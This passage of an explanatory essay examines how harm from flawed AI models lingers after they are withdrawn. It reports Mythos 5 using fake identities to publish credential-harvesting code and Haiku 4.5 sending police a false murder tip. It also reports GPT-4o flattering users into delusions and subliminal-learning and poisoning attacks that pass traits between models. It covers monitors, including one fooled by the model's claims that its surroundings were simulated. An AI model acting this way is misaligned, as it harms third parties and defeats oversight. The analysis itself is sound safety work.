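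The possible repairs depend on the harm. A company with a recent backup can restore records that Opus 4.7 deleted. If user data was copied, the company can't undo that and may have to tell the people whose data was copied, though Anthropic can delete its own copy.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and missed the January break-in. The company later widened the search to 481 million transcripts, used an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. The wider search, which was possible only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, found nothing else as severe.

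Mythos 5 caused a separate incident in July while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that the model created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub. People who maintain software on GitHub decide partly by reputation whose code to accept, so the clean-up includes finding the fake accounts and checking everything submitted from them.

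The false tip did much less damage but took longer to find. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there as though it might have information about a case.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days, shut down the automated process responsible and added a check to future tests. It told the police nine days later. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the centre that vets tips, and the police found it in their records only after Anthropic's call. They called the delay "unacceptable".

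Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among incidents with "minimal real-world impact". That is fair, but the impact was minimal because a spam filter caught the tip. If it had reached a detective, the detective would not have learned that it was false from the withdrawal of Haiku 4.5. Someone would have had to check it like any other lead, perhaps after contacting the victim's family.

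### People who talked to GPT-4o

The harms that users and their families attribute to GPT-4o built up over weeks or months. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its court response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk before he began using it.

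He died on 11 April, about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering update that it soon rolled back, so even an instant rollback could not have helped him. If his parents are right, the fault was already present in versions that OpenAI considered fit for use.

Seven more lawsuits followed in California that November. Four concern suicides, and in the other three, users say ChatGPT caused delusions or other psychological harm. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of rushing GPT-4o to market despite warnings from its own staff. These are one side's claims, and a court would have to decide whether the product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm.

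The New York Times had already examined the conversations of one of the plaintiffs, Allan Brooks, so their content is better established than in most of these cases. Brooks, a Canadian, spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He repeatedly asked whether this was real, and the chatbot kept assuring him it was.

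Evidence about larger groups is weaker on causes:

- Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters went looking for such cases, so their count doesn't show how common they are.
- OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway.
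- Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants decided for themselves how much to use it, so loneliness may have driven the use.

Some people came to serious harm while using ChatGPT, and GPT-4o sometimes encouraged false beliefs. No one knows how many of those people would have been well without ChatGPT.

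Replacing the model does little for someone who already holds such a belief. Brooks began to doubt his theory when he described it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. He later helped run a support group for people with similar experiences. Others needed hospital treatment or had to repair marriages and careers, and the work of helping them fell to families, doctors and volunteers.

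OpenAI announced the April rollback publicly. But a notice that an update had been too flattering might not alert someone whom the chatbot had been calling a genius for weeks, since he would have to suspect that the praise was undeserved. A chatbot company could write to the account holders with the most worrying conversations, much as a carmaker has to write to each owner of a recalled car, but this would mean searching private chats for signs of illness.

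### Code, documents and pictures

The Swedish company Lovable sells an AI tool that builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for its competitor Replit, noticed that some of these applications gave data from their databases to anyone who sent the right request, because the rules about who could read the data were missing or wrong. A scan of 1,645 applications built with Lovable found the fault in 170, about 10%. Those 170 exposed names, email addresses, financial details and keys to other services.

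Palmer told Lovable about the flaw in March and published it in late May. Lovable added a security check in between, but according to Palmer, it tested only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked.

A better check or model mainly protects applications that people build afterwards. The owner of an existing application still has to correct its rules, replace any exposed keys and try to find out who has seen the data. Many owners had chosen Lovable because they couldn't program, so they were poorly equipped to do any of this.

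*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) measured how long faults in AI-written code last. It used automatic checkers to find the problems introduced by more than 300,000 changes that AI tools had made to over 6,000 projects on GitHub. Nearly a quarter of the problems it could track were still there in the latest version of the code. Most were untidy or fragile code, far fewer were security holes, and some of the projects may not be in use. The figure still gives a sense of how much faulty code remains after a tool's developer replaces the model inside it.

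Documents can be easier to correct if they have one publisher. In July 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte that cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the errors. A corrected version appeared in October and disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, and the firm agreed to repay part of its fee. The correction took about three months and needed a specialist who knew the literature well enough to spot made-up references.

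Victims of harmful AI-generated pictures often have to search for the copies themselves. When xAI restricted Grok's image editing in January 2026, the sexualised pictures Grok had already made were still on X and on the phones of people who had saved them. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. This helps with public copies that the person can find, but not with privately saved copies, which someone may post again years later.

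### Traits that pass to later models

Developers often train one model on another model's answers because this costs less than paying people to write them. If the answers are openly flattering, the new model will probably learn to flatter, though a filter can remove the worst examples. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass through data that seem unrelated to it.

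Researchers told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls. This "teacher" then continued lists of random numbers. The researchers threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, and trained a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such change.

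The researchers then tested a more worrying trait, using a teacher that had become broadly hostile after training on insecure code. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student gave harmful answers to about 10% of innocuous questions, compared with none for the original model and less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

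The effect depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. For example, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its traits to Qwen. The exception was that traits did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the base matters. Write w for the base model's weights and w + d for the teacher's, as with the fine-tunes earlier. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jd. If the student starts at w and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its weights change by

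s = αJᵀJd,

where α is a positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

d · s = α|Jd|² ≥ 0.

The overlap is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whether the outputs are essays or lists of numbers. The argument doesn't apply to a student with a different base, because its J is different. It also covers only one small step, so experiments were needed to show that the effect survives ordinary training.

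Later findings differ on how robust the effect is. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small number of points in the data where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Leaving those tokens out of training, or making modest changes such as rewording the prompts, mostly removed the effect. The effect can evidently be stronger when an attacker designs the data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) adapted the method into an attack that worked between different models, even after another model had paraphrased every example.

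There seems to be no public case of a withdrawn commercial model passing on its flaw in this hidden way. But the conditions for it are ordinary, because a developer may well build its next version from the same base and train it partly on the old version's answers. A customer who moves a fine-tune to a corrected model may likewise train it on saved answers from the flawed one. To rule out an inherited flaw, developers and customers need records of which model version generated which data, so that they can discard the suspect data and retrain. Anyone who kept a copy of an open-weight model can continue producing such data after the model is withdrawn.

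### When four hours is fast enough

Anthropic and Amazon cut off Fable 5 about four hours after the government's order. That is usually fast enough for harm that builds up across many users. At the rates in the first section's example, fewer than two people would be hurt in that time.

Harm can also build up in one person over time. Brooks's conversation lasted three weeks, so a four-hour withdrawal at the end of the first week might have spared him most of it, but nobody had noticed the problem by then.

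When a single act causes the harm, stopping the model in time depends on whether someone notices the plan beforehand. Mythos 5 settled on its plan to upload malicious code by about the 69th of its 1,881 actions, and published the package that real systems installed at around the 1,400th. It spent much of the time in between trying to get an email address and a phone number to register with. Anthropic says the runs in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, at least seven hours passed between the plan and the upload. On that timing, a person who spotted the plan at once and needed four hours to stop the run would have prevented all the damage.

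Four hours was too long once the package was online, because the model began harvesting credentials about 60 actions later. By the same estimate, that is between 20 minutes and just over an hour.

The damage could have spread much further if real projects had depended on the package. In 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a popular package for connecting software to AI models. Nobody has attributed that attack to an AI. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM two hours and 32 minutes after the upload. It estimates that programs install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute and that 40% to 50% of those installations automatically took the newest version, which implies roughly 100,000 to 130,000 installations of the malicious code. If an AI agent had carried out this attack, switching off the agent would not have removed the package.

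Developers therefore need to block individual actions before they happen. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can interrupt a model while it works, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. Another kind of monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's upload because it treated as true the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated.

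Patches may also stop working during a long task. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run and inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier. Replacing the model helps more. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successor Mythos 5.1 about 30%.

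Recipients can also gain time by delaying what they accept. In its account of the LiteLLM attack, PyPI recommends "dependency cooldowns", in which a program waits a few days before it accepts a newly published version of a package. Even a one-day wait would have protected those installations, because PyPI had quarantined the malicious version by then. Banks do something similar when they hold an unusual payment. However, a cooldown also delays urgent repairs, which keeps known flaws in service for longer.
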